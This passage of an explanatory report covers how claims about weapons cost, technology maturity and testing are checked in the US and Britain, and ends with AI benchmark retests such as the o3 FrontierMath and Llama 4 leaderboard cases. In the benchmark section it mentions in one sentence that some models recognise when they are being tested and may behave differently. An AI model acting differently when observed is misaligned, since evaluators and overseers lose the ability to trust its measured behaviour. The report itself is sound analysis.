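Independent cost estimates and realistic field tests take a lot of skilled work, and the offices responsible for them were often understaffed. Around the turn of the century, officials in the United States and Britain promoted two quicker ways to adjust a claim. One was to score how far engineers had demonstrated a new technology. The other was to raise a cost estimate by a percentage based on how much similar projects had overrun.

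### Scoring a technology

A technology readiness level is a score from 1 (basic principle) to 9 (proven use) for how far engineers have demonstrated a technology. NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory already used the scale in 1999, when GAO's *Better Management of Technology Development Can Improve Weapon System Outcomes* recommended it as a model for the whole Pentagon, which generally agreed.

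An imaginary aircraft radio illustrates the main steps:

| Level | What engineers have shown |
|---|---|
| 3 | Studies and tests of separate elements, such as a circuit, support the idea. |
| 5 | Hand-built versions of the basic parts work when wired together on a board. |
| 6 | A generic model of the radio works in a laboratory. |
| 7 | A radio close to the final design works aboard a stand-in aircraft. |
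| 8 | The final radio works in the intended aircraft, alongside its other equipment. |
| 9 | The radio has worked on the aircraft through several test missions. |

A readiness level helps officials see how much engineers still have to prove, though it does not give them a new cost estimate. The Air Force laboratory accepted level 6 for a program's early risk-reduction phase and level 7 for full development. Most of the leading companies GAO visited wanted level 8 before they put a new technology into a product.

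If a technology isn't ready, officials can wait for it, use an older one, or go ahead and hope that engineers finish it in time. The Navy kept an existing weapon-ejection system for its Virginia-class submarine when the new one failed to mature. It also tested the submarine's new periscope at sea in 1992 and 1993 before making it a requirement in 1995.

### Cost growth with mature and immature technologies

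GAO studied 23 technologies, 19 from five weapon programs and four from Ford and the satellite maker Hughes. It asked the managers of each technology what level it had reached when it entered a product's design. Four of the products had been in development long enough to compare their costs and schedules:

| Product | Readiness levels at the start | Cost growth | Schedule slip |
|---|---|---|---|
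| Comanche helicopter | 3 to 5 | 101% | 120% |
| Army anti-tank submunition | 2 to 3 | 88% | 62% |
| Hughes HS-702 satellite | 6 | None | None |
| Ford's new Jaguar | 8 | None | None |

The gap is large, but both of the troubled products were weapons and both of the successful ones were commercial, so the table can't separate the effect of immature technology from other differences between military and commercial projects. The Pentagon had also changed the Comanche's scope, funding and pace, which added to its cost. The managers scored their technologies in hindsight, so those whose projects had gone badly may have remembered the technology as less mature than it had seemed at the time.

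Two weapon programs with more mature technologies, the Virginia-class submarine and a Marine Corps amphibious vehicle, would have made a better comparison. Both had stayed within 15 percent of their cost and schedule estimates, but GAO left them out of the table because it was too early to judge them. Despite its more mature technologies, the amphibious vehicle later went over its cost estimates and proved unreliable, and the Pentagon canceled it in 2011.

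Proving a technology before building it into a weapon still has a practical advantage. Researchers expect some of their tests to fail, and they can take the time to find out why. A program manager has to solve the same problem on a fixed schedule, while other engineers are designing the rest of the weapon around the unfinished part.

### Who assigns the score

The scores in GAO's study came from the people managing the technologies. At Ford, research managers and product managers agreed on the standards beforehand, and a product manager could refuse a technology that didn't meet them. Pentagon program managers often had to accept the technologies they were given. The key technologies for the anti-tank submunition did not go through the Army's research organizations, so its program manager had little information about how ready they were.

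Someone who wants a higher score can often get one without lying. They might treat an easy laboratory test as a realistic one, score each part separately when nobody has tried the parts together, or leave the riskiest technology off the list of those that need a score.

Funding rules made these problems worse. The Pentagon typically paid its research organizations to take a technology only as far as level 5, while weapon programs had much larger budgets, so researchers who wanted to continue their work had a reason to get it into a weapon program early. GAO's *Employing Best Practices Can Shape Better Weapon System Decisions* (2000) described wider incentives to exaggerate performance and understate cost and risk. Immature technologies still appear in today's rapid programs.

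A readiness level is still easier to check than a forecast, because each level refers to a demonstration that either took place or didn't. An auditor who doubts a score of 7 can ask which aircraft carried the radio and what happened.

Even an honestly assigned high maturity score confirms only part of what a developer promises. For example, the Jaguar team rejected a night-vision system that had reached level 8 because it cost too much.

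### Britain's allowances for optimism

Britain's finance ministry, HM Treasury, addressed optimistic estimates by telling officials to assume that a new project would overrun about as much as similar projects had. The overrun percentages came from *Review of Large Public Procurement in the UK* (2002), which the Treasury had commissioned from the engineering consultancy Mott MacDonald.

The consultants started with 80 projects from the previous 20 years, each worth more than £40 million, and found enough information to analyze 50. They compared the estimates in each project's business case, the document that justifies the spending, with the final cost and construction time, after adjusting for inflation. They sorted the projects into six types because projects built by different departments, such as prisons and hospitals, had similar overruns.

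HM Treasury's *Supplementary Green Book Guidance* adopted the resulting percentages:

| Project type | Example | Starting allowance for cost | Lowest allowance for cost | Starting allowance for time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard buildings | Prison | 24% | 2% | 4% |
| Non-standard buildings | Specialist hospital | 51% | 4% | 39% |
| Standard civil engineering | New road | 44% | 3% | 20% |
| Non-standard civil engineering | Innovative rail line | 66% | 6% | 25% |
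| Equipment and development | New software system | 200% | 10% | 54% |
| Outsourcing | Contracted computer services | 41% (running costs) | 0% | None given |

Officials reduce the starting allowance as the project team deals with specific risks. A well-managed project should aim for the lowest allowance by the time the government signs the main contract.

The equipment and development figure is the most relevant to weapons and the least reliable. These projects cost an average of 214 percent more than planned, which the consultants rounded down to a 200 percent allowance. A single project greatly raised the average, and information on such projects was harder to find than information on buildings and roads. Mott MacDonald considered the result plausible from its own experience but warned against applying the guidance directly to projects that involved a lot of research.

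The consultants had also noticed that officials tended to abandon current equipment projects once overruns reached 150 percent. A study of completed projects can therefore miss some of the worst failures, just as McNicol's averages exclude canceled weapons.

An allowance also has to match the stage of the estimate. In Mott MacDonald's study, capital costs overran by an average of only 1 percent on privately financed projects, against 47 percent on traditional ones. But the consultants measured the private projects from a later, more detailed business case, and the government had passed many of the risks to contractors. An official who applied the 1 percent figure to an early sketch of a project would badly underestimate its cost.

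### Reading an allowance from past overruns

Reference class forecasting lets officials choose how much risk of exceeding a budget they are willing to accept. An average overrun doesn't show that risk. The method draws on work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who recommended judging a plan by the results of similar ones rather than only by its own details. Britain's Department for Transport adopted it in the guidance *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning* (Flyvbjerg, 2004).

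Suppose a city estimates that a new tram line will cost £200 million. Its officials could work out an allowance in three steps:

1. They find ten completed tram lines with records of the final cost and of an estimate made at the same planning stage.
2. They put the overruns in order, which gives −5, 0, 5, 10, 15, 25, 30, 40, 60 and 150 percent.
3. They decide to accept a one-in-five risk of going over budget. An allowance of 40 percent would have covered eight of the ten earlier lines, so they plan for £280 million.

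If they would accept an even chance of an overrun, they could use 15 percent and plan for £230 million.

The average overrun in this example is 33 percent, or 20 percent without the worst project. The allowance for a one-in-five risk is 40 percent either way, because it is read from an ordered list. One disastrous project therefore affects it less than it affected Mott MacDonald's equipment average.

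However, the 40 percent allowance does not show how large an overrun could be. If the new line overran as much as the worst of the ten, it would cost £500 million. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's main guide to judging spending proposals, warns that cut-offs of this kind often miss rare but extreme costs.

To give projects an 80 percent chance of staying within budget, Flyvbjerg's reference class forecasts add 32 percent to cost estimates for roads, 55 percent for bridges and tunnels, and 57 percent for rail, according to *Rethinking Acquisition Reform* (Candreva, 2008). Candreva, a budgeting specialist at the Naval Postgraduate School, likens the method to the Pentagon's independent cost estimates. Unlike those estimates, a reference class forecast adjusts only the total and needs no engineering detail.

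### The Gray review

In 2009 Bernard Gray, a former adviser to Britain's Ministry of Defence, reviewed the country's defense equipment programs for the government. He found that the average program cost about 40 percent (roughly £300 million) more than planned and took 80 percent (about five years) longer.

Gray blamed much of this on competition for money. Each armed service had a reason to understate costs so that more of its equipment would fit into the budget. Companies wanted the programs to start, so they had little reason to correct a low figure. They could also expect to negotiate a higher price later, because the government rarely canceled a program. McNicol gives a similar explanation for American baselines. Mott MacDonald also found that some officials had aimed cost estimates at the figure they needed for approval.

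The 40 percent average is close to the 37 percent cost growth that McNicol found in tight-budget programs after 1969, although the two studies measured it differently. The average is far below the Treasury's 200 percent starting allowance for equipment. An official who had applied that generic allowance to a typical British weapon program, instead of one based on the department's own record, would probably have rejected many sound proposals.

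### How claimants can game an allowance

Managers who know the allowance in advance have a reason to lower their estimates. Suppose reviewers add 50 percent to every estimate and reject any project that then exceeds £150 million. If a manager expects a project to cost £120 million and says so, reviewers will raise the figure to £180 million and reject the project. If the manager submits £100 million instead, the adjusted figure will be £150 million, which is within the limit.

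Padding causes the opposite problem, because a standard allowance counts the same risk twice if a cautious team has already added a margin for surprises. Mott MacDonald sometimes could not tell whether the estimates in its records included such a margin. Officials can reduce the problem by requiring teams to report the basic estimate and any margin separately.

A claimant can also argue about which cases belong in the comparison. If the tram line's promoters persuade officials to drop the two worst projects as unusual, the allowance for a one-in-five risk falls from 40 to 30 percent.

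The system of reductions gives project teams another opportunity to be optimistic. In one of Mott MacDonald's worked examples, a team planning a specialist hospital lowers its allowance from 51 to 39 percent by listing the risks it has dealt with. One of its steps, considering only contractors that have delivered this type of project before, costs nothing. The consultants wanted clear evidence and an independent check before officials accepted any reduction, but these requirements bring back some of the work that a set allowance was meant to avoid.

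If officials regularly update an allowance using recent projects, widespread understatement should eventually raise it. The higher allowance would also apply to honest teams, giving them more reason to understate their own figures.

### Whether a larger budget gets spent

Candreva objects that higher estimates are self-fulfilling, a version of what opponents of independent estimates had argued. US agencies expect to spend all the money Congress gives them. If Congress gives a program enough money for an 80 percent chance of staying within budget, Candreva argues, the program will almost certainly cost at least that much. With a lower estimate, the final cost could be lower.

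On this view, some underestimates work like the ambitious targets companies set for their engineers. Candreva's example is the Navy's goal of building a Virginia-class submarine for $2 billion. Officials know they may miss such a target, but aiming for it could still save money.

The argument is plausible, but Candreva does not compare similar programs with larger and smaller budgets, and gives little weight to the harm done when low estimates lead officials to start more programs than they can afford. The one fully funded program in McNicol and colleagues' study is too little evidence to settle the question.

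*Optimism Bias Study*, by De Reyck, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, analyzed a larger sample of 2,050 projects run by Network Rail, which maintains most of Britain's railway track. Network Rail's guidelines told managers to add 60 percent to a project's basic cost at the first planning stage and 40 percent at the second. Of the projects with a first-stage estimate, 52 percent cost less than that estimate, which normally included the allowance. At least on these projects, managers did not automatically spend the full estimate.

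Another 26 percent cost exactly as much as the first-stage estimate. Managers may have spent up to the limit, as Candreva would expect, or someone may have copied the estimate into the records as the final cost. The researchers found many data-entry errors, so we can't tell from the figures which explanation is right.

De Reyck and colleagues nevertheless take the danger of overspending seriously. They recommend that officials leave the allowance out of a project's budget, use it to check whether the project would still be worthwhile at the higher cost, and hold any reserve centrally for a whole group of projects.

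In 2017 Britain's actuaries told the National Infrastructure Commission that "massive contingency allowances" distorted comparisons between projects, according to TransportXtra's *Rethink optimism bias, say actuaries* (2017). Two projects of the same type receive the same starting percentage allowance even if one team has been careful and the other careless, so the careful team can be at a disadvantage.

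### Whether allowances improved accuracy

Once the rail estimates included allowances, they were close to the final costs on average. Final costs averaged 3 percent above the first-stage estimates and 17 percent above the second-stage ones. Although 78 percent of projects finished at or below the first-stage estimate, 5 percent exceeded it by more than half.

De Reyck and colleagues concluded that an early rail estimate with no allowance needed an extra 64 percent, almost the same as the Treasury's 66 percent for unusual engineering projects. The comparison is weakened by how they calculated their figure. Network Rail had not recorded the allowances separately, so the researchers assumed that managers had followed the guidelines on average and worked backward to the basic cost. If managers had usually added less, the extra needed was below 64 percent.

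The sample also consisted mostly of small jobs, with a median final cost of £509,000. The researchers removed any project that had overrun by more than 500 percent or cost less than half its estimate, because they suspected errors or major changes of plan. They found little difference between small and large projects, but had few large ones. Complexity mattered more than size. On average, projects run by a group of organizations cost 12 percent more than estimated, while simpler ones matched their estimates.

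Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, compared Britain, which used reference class forecasting, with the United States, which did not. British projects were 12 percent above their target probability of finishing within budget, while American projects were 17 percent below theirs. Park credits the method with notably improving British estimates.

Britain and the United States differ in many other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the forecasts. Beating the target also does not show that the forecasts were accurate. If officials choose an allowance that should keep 80 percent of projects within budget and 90 percent stay within it, the allowance was probably too large, and money held for those projects could have been spent on something else.

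Allowances have not ended optimism. The National Audit Office, Britain's counterpart to GAO, found that it persisted and could still lead the government to start unviable projects, even though public managers knew about it and Treasury guidance covered it.

### Current British guidance

HM Treasury now requires officials to adjust for optimism at the start of every appraisal by raising estimates of cost and time and lowering estimates of benefits. They should base the adjustment on their own organization's average past errors, or on those of similar public bodies. Organizations without such evidence can use generic percentages instead.

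The old figures are still used for that purpose. HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) starts with an unusual engineering project priced at £100 million and adds the 66 percent allowance, for a total of £166 million. The team then spends £10 million on a measure that prevents a £30 million risk. This raises the project's own cost to £110 million and reduces the allowance to £36 million, bringing the total to £146 million.

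The government typically uses that £36 million figure to plan its reserves and does not give the money to the project team, which makes it harder for a manager to treat the allowance as money to spend.

The Department for Transport's *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs* requires an adjustment based on statistics from similar projects. The department also commissioned Oxford Global Projects' *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals*, which added more past projects and covered earlier planning stages. With estimates from several stages, officials can match the allowance to how far planning has progressed.

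## 2016 to 2026: faster buying and a smaller test office

Reviews, cost estimates and field tests take time, and a weapon that passes them all can still arrive too late to be useful. In the defense act for fiscal 2016, Congress gave the Pentagon a faster option, officially called the middle tier of acquisition, for systems that a military service can prototype or field within five years.

### How the rapid route works

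A service can use the route to build and demonstrate a prototype, or to put a mostly proven system into production. Some programs do both in turn, and others move to the traditional process after the prototype.

The law does not count a program on the rapid route as a major program, however much it costs. GAO found that seven new programs expensive enough to qualify as major had started on this route since its 2025 assessment. They avoid some of the requirements Congress set for major programs, including the Nunn-McCurdy requirement to notify Congress of large cost increases. The test office can choose to oversee rapid programs, but the law doesn't list them among the office's responsibilities.

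The main argument for buying faster is that technology changes much faster outside the Pentagon. In June 2026, GAO pointed out that commercial technology cycles last months, while major defense programs take years to deliver anything usable. It imagined a company that spends a decade and $10 billion on a smartphone without showing anyone a prototype, while its competitors release five generations of better products. Delays also cost money directly, because the Pentagon spends billions keeping 40- or 50-year-old aircraft in service when new ones such as the KC-46 tanker arrive late.

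Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth went further in a November 2025 speech, saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk" (Military Times, *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, 2026). The Pentagon would accept more risk of a failed purchase to reduce the risk of troops fighting with outdated equipment. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* also criticizes "the lagging pace of acquisitions".

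### Costs and delivery dates in 2026

The Pentagon expects the 104 programs in GAO's July 2026 assessment to cost more than $2.4 trillion. They include 75 major programs, 23 rapid ones and six that had not formally started.

GAO found that 46 of the 72 major programs with cost data had reported increases, totaling $122 billion, and 16 had reported decreases, totaling $47 billion. Some of the increase came from the Navy's plan to buy more Ford-class aircraft carriers rather than from overruns. Two of the three major programs without cost data had come from the rapid route and had not yet given an official estimate.

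The average of just over 12 years to a first usable capability is a forecast. The 43 major programs that had already delivered one took an average of about 11 years. Another 17 were expected to take 149 months, or just over 12 years. The average excludes six programs because they had no new delivery date.

GAO expects the average to rise because some programs have delayed earlier steps without changing their delivery dates. Among the programs it reviewed closely, only two had officially postponed their first capability by more than a year, down from six in the previous assessment. But eight others had delayed an earlier step, such as operational testing or the decision to start full production.

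Suppose a missile program allows a year between the end of testing and delivery to fix any faults. If testing ends six months late and the delivery date stays the same, the program reports no delay but has only six months left for repairs. Any serious fault will probably then delay delivery, and the program will announce that delay when officials have less time to arrange an alternative.

Failures in the first phase of operational testing helped delay the full-production decision for the Army's Precision Strike Missile by six months. The new date was later than the program's baseline allowed, but officials did not expect a similar delay to the missile's first capability. They may be right, since the Army says it has overcome the failures. The Navy had postponed the first capability of its Columbia-class submarine by only six months, although the lead ship was at least 18 months behind its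 contracted delivery date. Officials judging a schedule can learn more from the latest completed step than from the promised delivery date.

### Immature technology on the rapid route

Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 programs entered the rapid route with immature technologies. GAO generally counts a technology as immature at readiness level 6 or below, but accepts level 6 for satellites because testing in space is difficult. Some of the 18 programs had technologies at level 3 or 4. Eight of these programs were still on the route in 2026, and seven still had immature technologies.

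The count of 18 may be too low. Another 11 programs had started without identifying their critical technologies, so nobody could score them. The Army identified the critical technologies of its XM30 infantry vehicle only seven years after assigning the vehicle to the route, and then judged several of them immature.

Pentagon policy states that the rapid route is not for programs focused mainly on developing technology, but it sets no minimum readiness level. GAO recommended that programs either start with mature technologies or develop immature ones separately, and the Pentagon agreed.

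The F-15EX fighter entered the rapid route with its critical technologies at level 7 or higher and reached full production within five years. But it is an updated version of an older fighter, so it might have moved quickly under the traditional process too. The B-52 bomber's new engines also began on the rapid route, but they will take 14 years from the start of that effort to reach a first capability, which is longer than the average for major programs.

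Contractors' technology maturity scores also need checking. The Army program developing a replacement for the Stinger anti-aircraft missile assessed all of its critical technologies itself and rated some lower than the contractors had. Program officials were not certain why, but thought the contractors might have interpreted the scale less strictly.

### The Army's headset

In 2018 the Army began developing the Integrated Visual Augmentation System, an augmented-reality headset that soldiers could use to fight, rehearse and train. Microsoft built it, and the Army used the rapid route for several versions.

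The program started production with little evidence from realistic testing. Soldiers criticized version 1.0 in operational tests, and the Army did not run operational tests on version 1.1. It produced almost 10,000 headsets across the two versions. An Army evaluation found that the headsets were hard for soldiers to wear and performed no better than existing equipment.

Version 1.2 was supposed to be more comfortable and work better in low light, but GAO found that it did not adequately fix either problem. The Army skipped a planned operational assessment and decided not to produce this version either. In April 2025 it approved the transfer of Microsoft's contract to Anduril, a defense technology company. The Army plans to use 400 of the version 1.2 headsets to help design a successor.

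The nearly 10,000 earlier headsets are going into storage, though the Army may use some for testing. GAO put the program's estimated cost at $1.8 billion. The Army says the successor will build on lessons from the program and be easier to upgrade.

An auditor who checked only whether the program followed good procedures could have missed the problem. In its scorecard, GAO gave the headset program full marks for collecting user feedback and eventually defining a basic version that could meet users' needs. But the program did not use the feedback enough, and soldiers still found the headset less useful than their old equipment.

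### The GPS control system

Raytheon was developing the Next Generation Operational Control System for the Space Force to replace the software and equipment that control GPS satellites from the ground. Unlike the headset, it was a traditional major program.

In July 2025 the Space Force accepted delivery of the main part of the system, although the program office had to issue several waivers first. Pentagon officials who oversee developmental testing reported that it met all of its key requirements except the one for keeping GPS time accurate.

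The system was much less ready than that result suggested. When testers tried previously untested functions, such as moving satellites in orbit, they added to an already long list of faults. Some made the system unreliable or hard to use, and others affected its cybersecurity and its handling of the military GPS signal. The Space Force found more problems when it tested the system with the rest of the GPS network.

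That autumn the Space Force judged that finishing the new system carried much more schedule risk than upgrading the old one. It ended the program in April 2026, after more than 13 years of development and over $7 billion. As a result, the military cannot make full use of some advanced features on GPS satellites already in orbit.

The GPS system supports the case for changing the traditional process, because years of formal reviews did not produce a working replacement. But the headset failed on the rapid route for a similar reason, as the government accepted equipment in both programs before realistic tests had shown that it worked. GAO chose these programs as examples of waste, so they cannot show which route fails more often.

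### The 2025 cut to the test office

On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the test office. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) gives the reasons. An internal review had found work that was redundant, unnecessary or not required by law, and Hegseth believed it slowed the delivery of weapons.

The order limited the office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. It put the office's senior civilian leaders on leave and appointed Carroll Quade, a Navy testing official, as acting director. Contractor support had to end within seven days, although the office could ask for some of it back after 60 days.

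Counts of the office's staff before the order differ. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* reports 126 authorized civilian positions, 106 of them filled. A defense official quoted in Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) counted 82 civilians and 12 military staff. The order cut the civilian side by 63 to 76 percent, depending on the starting figure.

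Hegseth said the changes would save more than $300 million a year. CBS News reported in June 2025 that the office cost about $377 million a year. The salaries of fewer than 100 civilians would make up only a small part of the saving, so most of it had to come from contracts and other spending.

The Institute for Defense Analyses, which had provided technical experts and managed the Pentagon's raw test data, lost all its work for the office. Robert Behler, who led the office during the first Trump administration, doubted that 30 people could do everything the law required. Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, said the cuts "would amount to a reversal of congressional policy".

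The headset program's estimated cost equals about six years of the claimed savings, so preventing even a few such failures could pay for the office. But the office had its full staff for most of that program, and the Army still bought headsets it could not use. Estimating what the cuts might cost would require a reliable count of the bad purchases the office had prevented, and nobody has published one.

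### GAO's review of the cuts

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published on June 30, concluded that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity to oversee tests. Staff said they had more programs to cover, including some outside their expertise. They identified electronic warfare as a particular gap.

The office later regained some positions. GAO gives this breakdown of its authorized civilian positions:

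| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **89** | **30** | **45** |

The May figures add up to 89 instead of 126, so the table probably understates the losses. Even so, it shows that the cyber team regained most of its positions, while the land team still had only about a quarter of its original positions.

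The office also oversaw fewer weapons. Its list fell from 265 programs in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after ranging from 237 to 266 over the previous four years. The staff cuts do not explain every removal, since some programs had finished testing and the Pentagon had canceled or merged others. The office had also decided that some no longer needed its oversight. The list shrank by about a third, while authorized civilian positions fell by nearly two-thirds between May 2025 and January 2026.

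By February 2026 the test office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 rapid programs, although Congress had provided $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand that oversight. Staff worried that the military services could use the rapid route to avoid operational tests and tests of how weapons withstand enemy fire.

GAO's briefing slides describe other effects, as Senator Warren's office (2026) and Military Times reported. After the contract with the Institute for Defense Analyses stopped, staff lost access to the central store of test data for about two months. They also had fewer secure rooms for classified work. The office lost its senior deputy directors, whose rank, roughly equal to a two-star general's, had helped it deal with the services. Lower-ranking staff took over these roles while still overseeing programs.

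### The Pentagon's response

The Pentagon sent GAO technical comments on a draft of the review but no formal rebuttal. Three months earlier, Quade had defended the office's direction in DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), writing that it had reset its priorities to support faster buying and had kept its "objectivity and independence". The office planned to combine contractor, developmental and operational testing where possible, and to use more data from contractors' own tests.

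Combining tests could save time and reveal faults while they are still cheap to fix. But it also makes the test office rely more on data from companies that want their weapons to pass, and the office now has fewer people to check that data.

Congress had already tried to protect the office's budget. Section 904 of the defense act for fiscal 2026 requires the Secretary of Defense to request enough money for the office to carry out its legal duties. Congress also ordered a report on how the reorganization had affected testing, but the office missed the 60-day deadline and had not submitted the report by May 2026. In June the office was studying its staffing and workload.

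In its June review, GAO asked Congress to consider whether the law should explicitly require oversight of rapid programs and whether the Pentagon needed its own store of test data, but it made no formal recommendations. GAO had made 13 recommendations on testing policy in December 2025, including that testers get involved earlier. The Pentagon agreed fully with seven and partly with five, but Senator Warren's office said the Pentagon had not carried out any of them by August 2026.

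By July 31, 2026, all of the test office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, asked Hegseth to restore them and explain the removal (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). They also wrote that the Pentagon had provided no analysis to justify the 2025 cuts.

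### Whether weapons have become worse

GAO's review shows that the office has less capacity for oversight, but does not show that weapons have become worse. GAO warned that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented" shortfalls, but reported no confirmed cases. Its warning relied partly on interviews with the office's staff, who know the work well but have an interest in restoring lost positions.

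Little time had also passed since the cuts, and any effect could take years to appear. Many weapons that reached troops in the first year after the cuts would have gone through much of their testing before them.

If the office reported fewer faults, it would be hard to tell whether weapons had improved or testers had found fewer of their problems. Records of failures in service would be better evidence, especially if researchers could compare weapons that stayed on the oversight list with similar ones that left it. The researchers would need to know why each weapon left, because one that had already passed its tests should fail less often even without further oversight.

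## 2023 to 2026: AI capability claims and what retests found

Auditors often wait years to learn whether a weapon performs as promised, but outsiders can test an AI model soon after its release, sometimes with the same questions the developer used. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models for the government. Epoch AI, a research institute, and Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, also run tests. Their scores can differ from a developer's even when both sides are honest, because a score depends on how the test was run.

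### How a benchmark score is produced

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with rules for marking the answers. GPQA Diamond, one of the simplest, has 198 multiple-choice science questions that experts can answer but most other people can't. The evaluator puts each question into a standard prompt and sends it to the model, and a program picks out the letter the model chose. The score is the percentage of correct answers, usually averaged over several runs.

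Even this simple test can be run in different ways. Epoch AI found that four popular programs for running GPQA Diamond each worded the prompt differently. When it tried different prompts and settings on one model, the average score ranged from 74 to 80 percent, although chance could explain a spread that size on so few questions. Marking can also affect scores. Some older models scored about 15 percent in Epoch AI's tests, worse than random guessing, because they did not give their answers in the required format.

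Longer tasks leave more room for variation. In SWE-bench Verified, a model receives the code of a real software project and a description of a fault, and has to fix the fault so that hidden tests pass. The model works through a scaffold, which is software that gives it instructions and tools and carries out its actions. Epoch AI, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) give examples of how far such choices can move a score:

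| Choice | Test and model | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Three mathematics tests, GLM-5.2 | 5–10% lower without the developer's own prompt |
| Scaffold | SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi |
| Software connection to the model | Customer-service test, MiniMax's model | 23 percentage points, by MiniMax's account |
| Number of attempts | Very hard mathematics problems, GPT-5 Pro | 13% in one run, 17% if a success in either of two runs counts |

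The computing budget also affects test results, because a model that can reason for longer or try more approaches will often solve more problems. The test computer's memory can affect them too. Anthropic found that a strict memory limit can shut down a program that would otherwise have succeeded, because its memory use spiked briefly.

When a model gets several attempts at each problem, it can look excellent or poor depending on whether the test requires one success or success every time. Suppose a model has a 50 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt. Over four independent attempts, it has a 94 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.5⁴) but only a 6 percent chance of succeeding every time (0.5⁴). The first figure is useful to a programmer who can check each answer and discard the bad ones, but an agency that wants to run the model unattended needs the second.

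Google DeepMind has published a test of this kind of reliability, Humanity's First Exam, which measures how often models get easy questions right every time. Rojas (2026) reported in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that a competitor's model came first with 92.4 percent.

The public text that developers train models on can also include a benchmark's problems and solutions, and a model that has memorized an answer gets the same score as one that worked it out. Some models recognize when they are being tested and may behave differently, which is a greater problem for safety claims.

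### The o3 and Llama 4 scores

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved just over 25 percent of FrontierMath, a set of unpublished problems that typically take a mathematician hours. Earlier models such as GPT-4 had solved less than 2 percent, according to Fortune (2025). Epoch AI, which created FrontierMath, tested the public version of o3 in April 2025 and found that it solved about 10 percent (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*).

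OpenAI had tested a prerelease version. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a separate reasoning test, confirmed that the public model was different and used less computing power. Epoch thought OpenAI might also have used a better scaffold. Epoch used a set of 290 problems, while OpenAI may have used an earlier set of 180. The published scores don't show how much each difference contributed.

OpenAI's figure may have been accurate for the system it tested, but a buyer who relied on it would have received a model that solved fewer than half as many problems as expected when Epoch tested it. The military services created a similar gap in the 1980s when they tested weapons with unusually skilled crews.

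OpenAI had also paid for FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* reports that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems and acknowledges that Epoch had not explained the relationship clearly enough. Epoch tested models on 48 problems from a later, especially hard set. OpenAI had the questions and solutions for 28 of them, and Epoch withheld the other 20. Comparing a model's scores on the two groups can show whether OpenAI's access helped the model, but with so few problems only a large advantage would stand out.

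In April 2025, Meta promoted Llama 4's high rank on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the one they prefer. The votes were for an experimental version tuned for conversation, which developers could not download. Meta later acknowledged that this version differed from the one it had released.

### Retests that agreed with the developer

Those two cases attracted attention because the gaps were large. Epoch AI made a more systematic comparison using GPQA Diamond. It took the best model it had tested from each of eight developers, all released between 2023 and 2025. Seven of the developers had published their own scores:

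| Model | Developer's score | Epoch's score | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |

Chance could explain each of these differences, and Epoch concluded that systematic overestimation was rare. Six of the seven developers reported a higher score than Epoch's, but the average difference was about 1 point, which could also be chance. The method could not have detected mild exaggeration, because a developer's score had to differ from Epoch's by about 4 to 6 points to count as significantly different.

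Meta's score for Llama 4 Maverick held up reasonably well in this retest, even though the model's leaderboard entry had been misleading. A developer's record on one kind of claim may therefore be a poor guide to how accurate its other claims are.

Epoch AI included only one model per developer, which also left out a larger gap it had found earlier. Anthropic had reported 65 percent on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Epoch measured an average of 55 percent over 16 runs. Epoch attributed the gap to differences in settings but could not identify them, because evaluators often don't publish their prompts. Brundage and colleagues describe a similar problem with safety tests, whose exact conditions are rarely public.

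Other outsiders have reproduced developers' scores. CAISI matched the GPQA Diamond results reported by two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Z.ai. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, reports in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that it reproduced OpenAI's scores for GPT-5.4 on SWE-Bench Pro, another programming test. CAIS used Codex, OpenAI's own programming tool, which removed one of the main reasons for a mismatch.

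Some of these matches are weaker evidence than they appear. Evaluators often reproduce a known score to check that their own setup works. If they get a lower number, they may reasonably suspect their own mistake and keep adjusting the setup until the scores agree. Epoch AI describes a lot of such experimentation when it tests models through outside computing services, which sometimes cut answers short or return errors.

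### Choosing which tests to report

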